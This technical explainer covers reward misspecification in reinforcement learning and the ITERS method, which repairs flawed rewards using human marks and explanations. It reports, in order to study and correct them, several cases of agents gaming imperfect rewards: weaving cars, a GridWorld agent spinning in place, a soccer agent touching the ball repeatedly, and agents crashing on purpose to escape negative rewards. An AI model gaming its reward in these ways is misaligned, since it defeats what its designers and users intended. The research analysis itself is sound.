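# Using explanations to find and correct misspecified rewards learned from human feedback

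## Reward functions that leave something out, and what feedback can say

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behavior to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Engineers write it by hand, or another program estimates it from people's reactions to what the agent does. Either way, it can omit something people care about. Several research groups have tried to repair such omissions with human feedback, but they differ on whether the feedback needs to include a reason.

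*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car trained to drive on a four-lane highway. Its reward had two parts, one for avoiding other vehicles and one for keeping a safe speed. The reward ignored lane changes, and the car changed lanes more often than one whose reward penalized them. A simulated user, which is a program standing in for a person, objected when the car changed lanes more than twice in five steps of driving.

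### The car's reward in numbers

At every step the agent observes a *state*, here the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest others. It then chooses an *action*: change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as five steps of driving. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy whose trajectories collect the most reward on average.

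The simplest common reward is linear. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory, such as speed or the number of lane changes, and every feature has a weight:

R = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues learned from the researchers behind eight publications on driving agents how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the car drove acceptably.

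The documentation for a highway simulator, Farama Foundation's *Highway*, lists a default weight for each feature. A collision subtracts 1. Speed adds between 0 and 0.4 per step, rising evenly from 20 to 30 meters per second. A lane change adds 0. Suppose the car can either follow a slower vehicle at 25 meters per second or weave through traffic at 28. Leaving aside a small bonus for the right-hand lane and a final rescaling, the rewards for five steps of each are as follows.

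| | Steady drive | Weaving drive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed feature, summed over five steps | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Lane changes | 0 | 4 |
| Reward with lane-change weight 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Reward with lane-change weight −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With a weight of zero on lane changes, weaving carries no penalty, and the speed it gains raises the total reward. A passenger who would subtract 0.3 for each lane change ranks the two drives in the opposite order.

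The problem extends beyond this numerical example. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied agents that shift resources among several attributes of the world, with a reward that rises with some attributes and omits the rest. They proved that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites nine publications whose driving rewards omit passenger comfort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists frequent lane changing among the usual measures of discomfort.

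Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for lane changes would also discourage a car from moving away from a vehicle or pedestrian that behaves unpredictably. A flat penalty of 0.3 per change would also count the first lane change as heavily as the fourth, although the simulated user of Gajcin and colleagues tolerates two. A feature that counted only the changes after the second, given a negative weight, would fit that user better.

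### Wrong weights and absent features

The *true reward* is the reward function that matches what the user wants. Experimenters know it in simulations, but the learner never does. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent actually receives or has learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward misspecification* as the proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's ordering of outcomes. Doubling every weight changes the rewards but not the ordering, so it does no harm. Setting the lane-change weight to zero, however, reverses the order of the two drives in the table.

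Knox and colleagues used the same idea to test published reward functions for driving. Practically everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that crashes halfway to its destination, so the researchers estimated the total reward of each. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total reward.

A misspecification is worth correcting when it leads to behavior the user does not want. Some reversals do not, because they concern trajectories the agent would never take. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine misspecified rewards for four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood-glucose management, and trained agents on each. Five of the nine produced policies that scored poorly on the true reward. With one of the five, a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly,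 the harm appeared abruptly as the agent's neural network got larger.

The error can lie in the weights or in the list of features. The highway simulator already has a setting for lane changes, which is zero, so a designer who learns that the passenger dislikes them only needs to change that number. Pan and colleagues call this kind of error *misweighting*, where the proxy and the true reward include the same considerations but weight them differently.

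A missing feature is harder to fix. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its reward function can weight only efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. If the person wants the cup kept away from their body, no combination of those weights can express that preference, and a learner that only adjusts weights will attribute the person's feedback to efficiency, the table or the laptop.

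### What people can say about behavior

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost any kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person often doesn't see. The learner assumes that the chosen option tends to have a high true reward. What the learner can conclude depends on which options the person passed over.

The most basic feedback marks one action as good or bad. The person must know the right action at each moment, which Gajcin and colleagues consider unrealistic for tasks like driving, where many faults show only over several steps. Weaving is one such fault, since a single lane change is harmless. The state in the highway example records positions and speeds but not earlier lane changes, so a penalty tied to one state and one action cannot single out the fourth change.

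A *mark* covers a longer stretch, from the step where the user indicates that unwanted behavior starts to the step where it ends. In a *comparison*, the user sees two trajectories and chooses the better one. A *demonstration* is a whole trajectory that the person produces, for instance by driving the car, and the options passed over are all the other drives the person could have made. In a *physical correction*, the person intervenes while the machine is moving, by pushing a robot arm aside or taking hold of the car's steering wheel. The learner then estimates the trajectory the person wanted and treats it as better than the original.

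Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The method searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior would be the best available, or close to it. The agent can then pursue that reward in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

Demonstrations are informative, but people can't always provide them, and they aren't always reliable. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, note that few people can steer all the joints of a robot arm through a desired motion. They also cite their group's earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually prefer one that drives more defensively. Comparisons avoid both problems, which partly explains their popularity.

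The usual model of how people answer comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A over B) = exp(β × R(A)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

where R is the person's true reward and β, the *rationality parameter*, states how reliably the answers follow it. For the passenger in the table the steady drive is worth 1.0 and the weaving drive 0.4. At β = 1 the formula gives a 65 percent chance that the passenger picks the steady drive, and at β = 5 it gives 95 percent. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β grows without limit the passenger never errs.

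The value of β is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights before comparing values of β. A person's β can also vary with the method of questioning. In a pilot with a few real users, Basu and colleagues estimated an average β of 1.6 under one method and 5.65 under another.

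A learner uses the formula in reverse. It has the choices but not the weights, so it looks for the weights that make those choices most probable.

### What one comparison leaves open

A comparison has two possible answers, and so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, take this limit as their starting point. For linear rewards the limit has a simple geometric form, which Jeon and colleagues describe: each comparison draws a flat boundary through the space of possible weights and discards everything on one side. If an error-free passenger chooses the steady drive over the weaving one, the learner can conclude only that

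−1.5 × w(speed) − 4 × w(lane changes) ≥ 0.

The two coefficients are the differences between the drives in the table. Many pairs of weights satisfy the condition. One is the passenger's own, 0.4 for speed and −0.3 for lane changes. Another is −0.4 for speed and 0 for lane changes, which describes someone who dislikes speed and doesn't mind lane changes. The steady drive scores exactly 0.6 higher under either pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula assigns the same probability to the choice whatever β is. A learner that began with even odds between the two pairs still has even odds afterward, and would even after a thousand more choices between the same two drives.

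A different pair of drives would help distinguish a passenger who dislikes weaving from one who dislikes speed. Suppose the passenger compares the steady drive with one that stays in its lane at 28 meters per second. The passenger who dislikes weaving tends to pick the faster drive, and the one who dislikes speed tends to pick the slower. At β = 5, each does so with 95 percent probability, so the answer gives about 0.7 of a bit of information about which passenger is choosing.

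How much a given amount of feedback settles therefore depends heavily on what the feedback is about. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow the range of possible reward weights in a simulated environment. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it the most, because each one imposes many conditions on the weights, while a comparison or a correction imposes one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it the most, because they can rank any trajectory against any other. The study also shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If a road were so crowded that a car could gain speed only by weaving, no comparison between drives on it would separate a dislike of speed from a dislike of weaving.

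A learner in that position may settle on the wrong feature. In *causal confusion*, a learned reward relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people prefer. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) traces the term through earlier work on agents that copy demonstrations and on ordinary reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward that responds only to color fits every answer but fails when the robot meets a large blue box beside a small red one.

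Ordinary testing can miss the error. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of the problem in learning from comparisons, stresses that new comparisons from the same source repeat the same coincidence. The learned reward predicts them well, and the failure appears only once an agent optimizes that reward. In the highway example, a reward that penalized only speed would slow the car but give it no incentive to stop weaving.

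### Where the missing reason could come from

The person could supply the missing information by explaining their feedback. A passenger who marks five steps and points to the car's sideways position, or who chooses the steady drive and says that the other one weaves, rules out a dislike of speed as the reason. ITERS, the method of Gajcin and colleagues, lets people attach explanations to the steps they mark, while Basu and colleagues ask people which of seven driving features decided a comparison. The answer can carry up to 2.8 bits, nearly three times the limit for the comparison itself. Such methods rely on people knowing their own reasons and on the learner having a feature that matches the answer.

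Alternatively, the learner could report that its current reward depends on speed, or that it cannot separate speed from lane changes, and the passenger could then approve or correct the report. The passenger would not have to diagnose the fault unaided, provided the report is accurate and they can understand it.

Better comparisons, more varied environments or a different learning procedure might also be enough without any explanation. The drive at 28 meters per second in a single lane is evidence for this, since one comparison involving it gave most of the information that a stated reason would have. But somebody had to suspect that speed and lane changes were the two possible reasons before choosing that drive, and the traffic had to leave room for it.

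## Turning a limit on lane changes into a learned penalty

ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping) is meant for a person who can recognize bad driving but could not write a better reward function. Developers already train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and train again by hand, and Gajcin and colleagues designed ITERS to automate this process. A neural network learns a penalty from the person's marks and explanations, and ITERS adds it to the original reward.

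### One round of feedback

On the simulated highway, a round of ITERS goes as follows.

1. The agent trains for k steps on the current reward (k = 10,000).
2. The program runs the partly trained agent and shows the user the m complete drives that earned the most reward (m = 10).
3. The user marks where an unwanted stretch starts and ends, up to l steps (l = 5), and can attach an explanation.
4. The program makes p altered copies of each marked stretch (p = 10,000), varying whatever the explanation does not name. This is *augmentation*.
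5. A neural network, written R_s, trains on the copies to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch.
6. The agent resumes training, and the network's prediction now lowers its reward.

The rounds continue until the user is satisfied or the program reaches a set number, which was 50 on the highway.

A partly trained agent still does many things at random, so Gajcin and colleagues present the user with only its ten best drives, which show what the current reward encourages. But the user can't object to a fault that never appears in those ten, such as one that occurs only in an unusual traffic jam.

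The network needs inputs of equal length, so the program cuts stretches that are too long and pads short ones with random states and actions. It also records each stretch's true length and keeps it in every copy.

### What each explanation holds fixed

This way of augmenting feedback comes from EXPAND, an earlier method that varies the unimportant parts of a single state. ITERS applies it to whole stretches of behavior and accepts three kinds of explanation. The limit of two lane changes in five steps fits all three.

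With a *feature explanation*, the user names part of the state, here the car's sideways position. In the copies, the program keeps that position at each of the five steps and randomizes the other features. The state has five numbers for each of the five vehicles, so five steps contain 125 numbers, and the explanation fixes five of them.

The program also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the fixed feature so that the network will recognize near matches. In an example from the simulator's documentation, Farama's *Observations*, cars four meters apart sideways differ by 0.04 on the normalized scale, so noise forty times smaller would not move a car into another lane.

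With an *action explanation*, the user points to the steering actions. The copies keep the sequence of actions but vary the surrounding states, including the car's starting lane.

A *rule explanation* is a condition on the whole stretch, in a notation resembling SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Gajcin and colleagues give an example that limits changes of speed. The same form works for lanes:

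COUNT[lane(s_t) ≠ lane(s_{t−1})] > 2

Here s_t is the state at step t, and the copies are random stretches that satisfy the condition. The state doesn't include a lane number, so someone would first have to convert sideways positions into lanes. Otherwise, every slight drift within a lane would count as a lane change.

The simulated highway user gave feature explanations. Gajcin and colleagues tested rules only in a stock-ordering task.

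### How much one mark covers

An idealized example shows how much the choice of explanation matters. The four lanes are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and the car can move at most one lane per step. The user marks a stretch in which the car occupies lanes 1, 2, 1, 2, 2. Its three lane changes break the limit.

From each of the five positions to the next, the car either stays in its lane or moves to a neighboring one. This allows 178 lane sequences.

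| Lane changes | Lane sequences | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 24 | yes |
| 2 | 60 | yes |
| 3 | 64 | no |
| 4 | 26 | no |

Ninety sequences break the limit. A feature explanation produces 10,000 copies of only one of them (1, 2, 1, 2, 2), each in different traffic, while a rule covers all 90, with about 111 copies of each if the program draws them evenly.

An action explanation falls in between. The marked actions are right, left, right, idle, and they break the limit when the car starts in lane 1, 2 or 3. From lane 4 the car can't make the first move right, and according to Farama's *Actions* the simulator treats an unavailable lane change as idling. The car then changes lanes only twice, but a copy with those actions would still count as marked.

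If the network learned only the sequences in its training data, covering the limit would take one mark with a rule, 46 with action explanations and 90 with feature explanations. In practice, after training on copies of several weaving sequences, the network may also predict marks for others outside that data, so the example describes the training data and not the final penalty.

A rule also requires the user to know the threshold. A passenger who feels that the car weaves too much can point to its sideways position without deciding whether the limit is two changes or three. If they state a rule with the wrong number, the error affects all 10,000 copies.

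The limit in this example may be too loose. A car that changes lanes at every other step never makes more than two changes in five steps, counted as in the table. The Farama Foundation's defaults for the simulator are one decision per second and 40-second drives, so such a car could change lanes about 20 times per drive without penalty.

### From marks to a penalty

The program keeps a buffer B of stretches of driving and a list M with a count for each stretch. At the start, the stretches in B come from an agent fully trained on the original reward, and every count is zero.

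After each round, the program checks whether the newly marked behavior is already in the buffer, comparing only what the explanation names. If it is, the program raises the old counts by one and gives the new copies the raised count. Otherwise, the new copies start at one. In round i the updates are

B(i) = B(i−1) ∪ D(i)

M(i) = M(i−1) ∪ M_new

where D(i) contains the new copies, M_new contains their counts, and M(i−1) already includes any increases.

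Suppose the user marks the lane sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 in both of the first two rounds and gives a feature explanation each time. After the first round, the buffer holds 10,000 copies of the sequence, each with a count of one. After the second, it holds 20,000, each with a count of two. If the user marks the sequence 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 for the first time in the third round, its copies enter the buffer with a count of one.

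The network then trains on the whole buffer, and its prediction enters the agent's reward at every step:

r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) − λ × R_s(last l steps)

R_env is the original reward, a_t is the action at step t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula in the paper adds the penalty term, but the term has to be negative, because R_s predicts a number of marks and Gajcin and colleagues describe a penalty that grows with that number. Adding it would increase the car's reward for the driving its user dislikes.

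In the earlier comparison of a steady and a weaving drive, weaving gained 0.12 of reward per step through extra speed. The highway tests used values of λ from 0.5 to 2, but this example uses 0.05 to keep the arithmetic simple. If the network predicts the counts correctly, a car that weaves continuously loses 0.05 per step after one mark, 0.10 after two and 0.15 after three. Steady driving becomes the better choice after the third mark, because the penalty then exceeds the 0.12 gain.

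The user never has to quantify how much they dislike the behavior. They keep marking it until it stops, and then the count stops rising. However, the procedure has no step that lowers a count, so a mistaken mark stays in the buffer.

The starting buffer can also hinder the user's corrections, because the original agent weaves and all of its driving starts with a count of zero. When the user marks a stretch and gives a feature explanation, the count rises only for stretches with the same lane sequence. The rest of the recorded weaving keeps training the network toward no penalty until the user marks those sequences too.

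### Shaping that should change the best policy

*Reward shaping* means adding a term to the reward the agent is trained on. Its traditional purpose is to speed up learning when the original reward comes rarely, without changing the goal, but a careless addition can change it anyway. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

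Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that says how much the agent values a reward one step later. With γ = 1, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, and a whole trajectory gains only the potential of its last state minus that of its first. A round trip gains nothing.

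Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate this with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. The agent gains 1 from each round trip, so it earns more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

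If the potential rises by 3 with each state along the way, a move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back gives −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as before the shaping.

Ng and colleagues proved that *potential-based shaping* never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling, may make a different policy best unless one assumes more about the environment.

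ITERS cannot use this safe form, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward, which is the policy ITERS needs to change. If a car moves from lane 1 to lane 2 and back, a potential based on its lane would add no net penalty over the whole maneuver.

Making the potential depend on the agent's history would not help either. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on every state the agent has visited, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also builds history-dependent additions that preserve the best policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another way to protect the original goal, which is to shrink the added term until it disappears by the end of training, whereas in ITERS the added term grows with every mark.

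Without such a guarantee, an error in the learned penalty can make the driving worse. Farama's *Rewards* warns that negative rewards may lead an agent to crash on purpose, since a crash ends the drive and prevents further losses. The simulator keeps its own rewards between 0 and 1 for this reason, but the penalty in ITERS can push the total below zero.

A car that can avoid the penalty by staying in its lane gains little by crashing. The risk of crashing is greater if the network also predicts marks for ordinary driving, because then every step is penalized.

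### A penalty that depends on the past

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The penalty in ITERS depends on the last five steps, but the highway state doesn't include completed lane changes. At most, it shows that a lane change is in progress, through the car's sideways speed.

Suppose the car is in lane 2 behind a slow truck. Another lane change breaks the limit if the car has changed lanes in two of the last three steps, but not if it has been in lane 2 for a minute. The positions and speeds could be identical in both cases.

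The agent in the tests was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action in a given state. When identical states lead to different penalties, its estimate settles somewhere between them. The car may then change lanes too rarely when it has made few recent lane changes and too often when it has made many.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) illustrates the same difficulty with a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. An agent that ignores this history behaves suboptimally. Adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

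Three yes-or-no entries are enough for the lane limit, one for each of the last three opportunities to change lanes. A *reward machine* can keep this record. It has a finite set of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its current state.

*Reward Machines* (2020) shows that reward machines can represent any reward that depends on the past only through a finite set of patterns. A penalty for exceeding the limit on lane changes is one such reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the added memory lets standard algorithms work again.

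However, the penalty in ITERS comes from a neural network and may depend on more than lane changes. The safe choice would be to give the agent everything the network receives, which is 125 numbers and the recent actions, instead of the current 25 numbers. For agents that learn from images, Farama already offers a similar option that stacks several frames.

An agent without memory can still obey the limit by rarely changing lanes. Counting lane changes would make this look like success, even though the user allowed two in five steps.

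### Traffic that could not exist

Randomizing most of a scene ignores how cars move, so a copy might shift the car between lanes while its sideways speed stays at zero, put two cars in the same place, or move a truck 50 meters backward in one step.

Rules can also lead to impossible driving. If the program in the lane example drew each of the five lanes in a sequence independently, it could produce 1,024 sequences. Of these, 756 contain more than two lane changes, but only 90 of those never jump across a lane.

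The network could fit the counts in these scenes fairly well by separating realistic traffic from scrambled traffic, without using lane changes. The stretches that start with a count of zero come from the simulator and obey its physics, while most stretches with higher counts come from randomization. A network that learned this distinction would predict almost no marks for any real drive, so the penalty would have little effect.

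This would be causal confusion, produced by the step meant to isolate the right feature. Realistic stretches that match what the user marked do receive positive counts, but the randomized copies can far outnumber them.

Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their randomization is simple and propose more realistic copies as future work. One option would be to repeat the marked lane changes in the simulator with different surrounding traffic. This would make the scenes physically possible but require more computation.

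### The given reward as an opponent or as evidence

Most earlier methods for guiding an agent with human feedback during training assume that the person and the reward function agree, so feedback only speeds up learning. Gajcin and colleagues argue that developers often face a different situation, in which the reward encourages the behavior the person objects to. They present ITERS as the first method that uses human feedback to correct such a reward.

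ITERS adds the learned penalty to the original reward, so the car still learns to avoid collisions and keep up its speed, and the user only has to object to the weaving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also repairs a flawed reward, but uses comparisons to do so.

*Inverse reward design* treats the given reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behavior in the environment they had in mind:

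P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × E)

Here E is the average true reward of the behavior that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β is the designer's rationality parameter. The learner applies Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each candidate true reward.

The calculation is hard because it involves every proxy the designer could have written and the behavior each would produce. In one of the paper's two approximations, the learner runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations of the behavior the actual proxy produces.

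In one example, a robot's designer thinks about grass, dirt and targets but forgets that lava exists. The training map has no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior there, and the weight the designer chose is no evidence of how the robot should treat lava. The robot therefore draws several candidate rewards from its distribution over possible rewards and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward among them.

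On simulated test maps that were 5 percent lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had only 50 raw sensor values and no lava indicator. But the task was much harder for every method when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier's output.

The highway example shows where this reasoning fails. Suppose the designer can give lane changes a weight of 0, which makes the car weave in traffic, or −0.3, which makes it drive steadily. The learner starts with a 50% probability that the designer minds lane changes. The designer tests the car in traffic, sees it weave and keeps the weight at 0.

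With β = 5 and the rewards from the earlier table, a designer who dislikes lane changes would do this about 5 percent of the time, and one who doesn't mind them would do it about 95 percent of the time, so the learner becomes 95 percent sure that weaving is acceptable.

If the designer had tested the car on an empty road where it never weaved, both weights would have produced the same drive, and the odds would have stayed even. In traffic, a cautious learner would then drive steadily because that has the better worst case. The steady drive scores 1.0 under either reward, while the weaving drive scores 0.4 if the designer dislikes lane changes.

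Inverse reward design therefore helps with faults that the training environment could not reveal. If the designer could see a fault and left it in place, the method treats it as probably intended. ITERS, by contrast, is for users who see the fault and object to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution also makes their robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The car would likewise avoid harmless lane changes. The researchers also assume linear rewards and a fairly simple model of designers' mistakes, and they leave studies with real people to future work.

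A designer can supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards into one estimate. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) instead have the designer choose repeatedly from small sets of reward functions. The program selects each set based on how informative the designer's choice is likely to be.

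Their example is a shopper who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward for price and stops, and her assistant picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight she wants. She never notices that the reward ignores overnight travel.

The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favorite, but she reveals the missing penalty by choosing the second.

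The designer can also answer a question by setting the weights of a few features while the program holds the rest fixed. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small, randomly chosen sets of rewards were enough for the program to perform better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

Gajcin and colleagues object that this approach requires that every component of the reward be known in advance and that the user fully understand how each one affects behavior. The second part of the objection is too strong because, as Mindermann and colleagues point out, a designer choosing from a small set of rewards can inspect the behavior each one produces. A passenger could watch the steady and weaving drives and choose between their rewards without knowing any weights.

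The first part is more convincing. The method can recover rewards built from more detailed features than those in its questions, including one with hundreds of interactions between features. But the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. If none of the candidates can include a penalty for lane changes, the method can't learn one, whatever answers it gets.

ITERS needs no such list because its network works directly from states and actions. However, it too needs the state to include the car's sideways position.

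It also depends on the fault appearing in the drives the user watches. To find faults that don't appear there, Dragan and He (2020), in *Assistive Robust Reward Design*, suggest a system that would treat the current reward as one in a series of versions and search for the environments most likely to narrow down what the designer wants. Their driving examples include one in which the car brakes hard and stops and another in which it crashes. The designer could then revise the reward before the car meets such a situation on the road.

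## Tests of explained feedback in simulated driving, stock ordering and games

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three simulated tasks. In each one, they deliberately left something out of the reward and programmed a simulated user to object to the resulting behavior.

| Task | Missing from the reward | What the simulated user marks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | Action: the four turns |
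| Highway | Penalty for lane changes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Feature: the car's sideways position |
| Stock ordering | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | Rule: COUNT(ACTION > 0) > 5 |

The GridWorld agent moves on a five-by-five board by stepping forward or turning 90 degrees clockwise. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. If the goal is four squares straight ahead, walking there would give a total of 1 − 4 = −3, so the agent spins on the spot for a total of 0 instead.

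The stock-ordering agent runs a shop for 14 days. Each day it decides how many items to buy and then sells as many as customers want, about 30 on average. The reward counts sales, the price of the stock and a penalty for running short. Because deliveries are free, the agent loses nothing by ordering every day.

All the agents were deep Q-networks. The program made 10,000 copies of every marked stretch. ITERS ran for 50 rounds in GridWorld and on the highway, and for 30 in stock ordering. A highway run contains 500,000 decisions, or about 139 hours of driving at one decision per second. For comparison, Gajcin and colleagues trained one agent on the flawed reward and another on the true reward. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds.

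### How strong the penalty had to be

The tests varied λ, the strength of the learned penalty.

| Task | Values of λ tested | Best value | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 |
| Stock ordering | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Highway | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5, 1 |

With the best value, the GridWorld and stock-ordering agents performed about as well as the agents trained on the true reward. The highway agent's lane changes fell to the same number as those of the agent trained on the true reward.

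A stronger penalty didn't always work better. In GridWorld, λ = 0.2 corrected the agent more slowly than λ = 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty also discourages good behavior, because every action then carries a large penalty. This is plausible because the agent can turn only clockwise, so it needs three turns to face left. A network that can't distinguish three turns from four would penalize some of the shortest routes to the goal.

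The best values of λ differ by a factor of 20, and Gajcin and colleagues found them by hand. A developer who uses ITERS to avoid choosing a weight for lane changes still has to choose λ, without an agent trained on the true reward for comparison.

The highway results also suggest that the learned penalty was weaker than the number of marks implies. With the simulator's default settings, Farama's source code rescales rewards from the range −1 to 0.5 to the range 0 to 1, which divides every difference by 1.5. The extra speed from weaving in the earlier example therefore adds 0.08 per step instead of 0.12. If the network predicted just one mark for all weaving, λ = 0.5 would subtract 0.5 per step, about six times the gain from weaving. Yet neither λ = 0.5 nor λ = 1 reduced lane changes within 50 rounds.

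One possible reason is that the network predicted far less than one mark for most real weaving. Another is that the agent, which has no record of its earlier lane changes, could not learn which actions caused the penalty. The published results fit either explanation.

Gajcin and colleagues judged the driving by lane changes because the agents' total rewards barely differed, which they attributed to the same rescaling. With a penalty of 0.3 per lane change, the steady and weaving drives from the earlier example earn 1.0 and 0.4 over five steps before rescaling, and 4.0 and 3.6 afterward. The remaining gap is small compared with the reward both drives earn for not crashing.

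Lane changes directly measure what the simulated user cared about. However, the main text doesn't report the corrected car's speed or crash rate, so a car that had become slower or less safe would look just as successful.

### Three marks or 123

With the best λ, the simulated user marked an average of 3 stretches in GridWorld, 4.34 in stock ordering and 123.33 on the highway. Gajcin and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. Spinning always looks the same, so repeated marks only strengthen the penalty. Weaving can take many forms, and the highway's continuous state makes it harder to generalize from one form to another.

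But the tasks also used different kinds of explanation. A week has 128 possible patterns of ordering and not ordering, and eight include more than five orders. The rule in the stock-ordering task covers all eight with a single mark. In the previous section's idealized highway example, 90 lane sequences break the limit, and a feature explanation covers one of them at a time. A rule about lane changes might have sharply reduced the highway total, even with the same traffic and continuous state.

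The simulated GridWorld user marked at most one stretch per round, while the simulated highway user marked every five-step stretch that broke the limit, including overlapping ones. If a car changes lanes six times in a row, five overlapping stretches break the limit. A person would probably mark that once, so the 123 marks may represent far fewer episodes of weaving.

The stock-ordering user, too, marked every week that broke the limit. Ten 14-day episodes contain 80 seven-day stretches. The user made an average of 4.34 marks over 30 rounds, so the agent's best episodes rarely broke the limit, unless the count leaves out repeats.

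Counting marks also leaves out the time spent looking for them. In the highway test, the user sees ten drives in each of 50 rounds. At the simulator's default length of 40 seconds, those 500 drives take more than five and a half hours to watch. A person in the GridWorld test would have to look through 500 episodes to make three marks, unless they stopped early.

### No test without explanations

Every ITERS run in the paper's main text includes explanations. The experiments show that marks and explanations together can correct a flawed reward, but they don't measure what the explanations add.

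Gajcin and colleagues argue that they had no similar earlier method to compare with. They could have compared ITERS with a version without explanations, since it already treats explanations as optional. In the highway task, the network would have learned from about 123 marked stretches instead of 1.2 million copies. Another run could have randomized parts of each stretch regardless of what the user named, to show whether any benefit came from the explanations or just from more training data.

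In an appendix, Gajcin and colleagues compare the original highway agent with the corrected one. They fit if-then rules to the original agent's choices and check how well each agent's actions agree with those rules. The comparison helps describe how the driving changed, but it doesn't test whether the explanations mattered.

The paper ends with a plan to test ITERS on real users. Gajcin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, lists ITERS among earlier projects that it does not cover. Its user studies tested explanations that a program gives to people. In one, people saw situations similar to the original in which the agent would have acted differently, which helped them understand the agent better than examples from an existing method did. In the other, people saw altered situations in which the outcome stayed the same. They rated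 these explanations highly but did not understand the agent significantly better.

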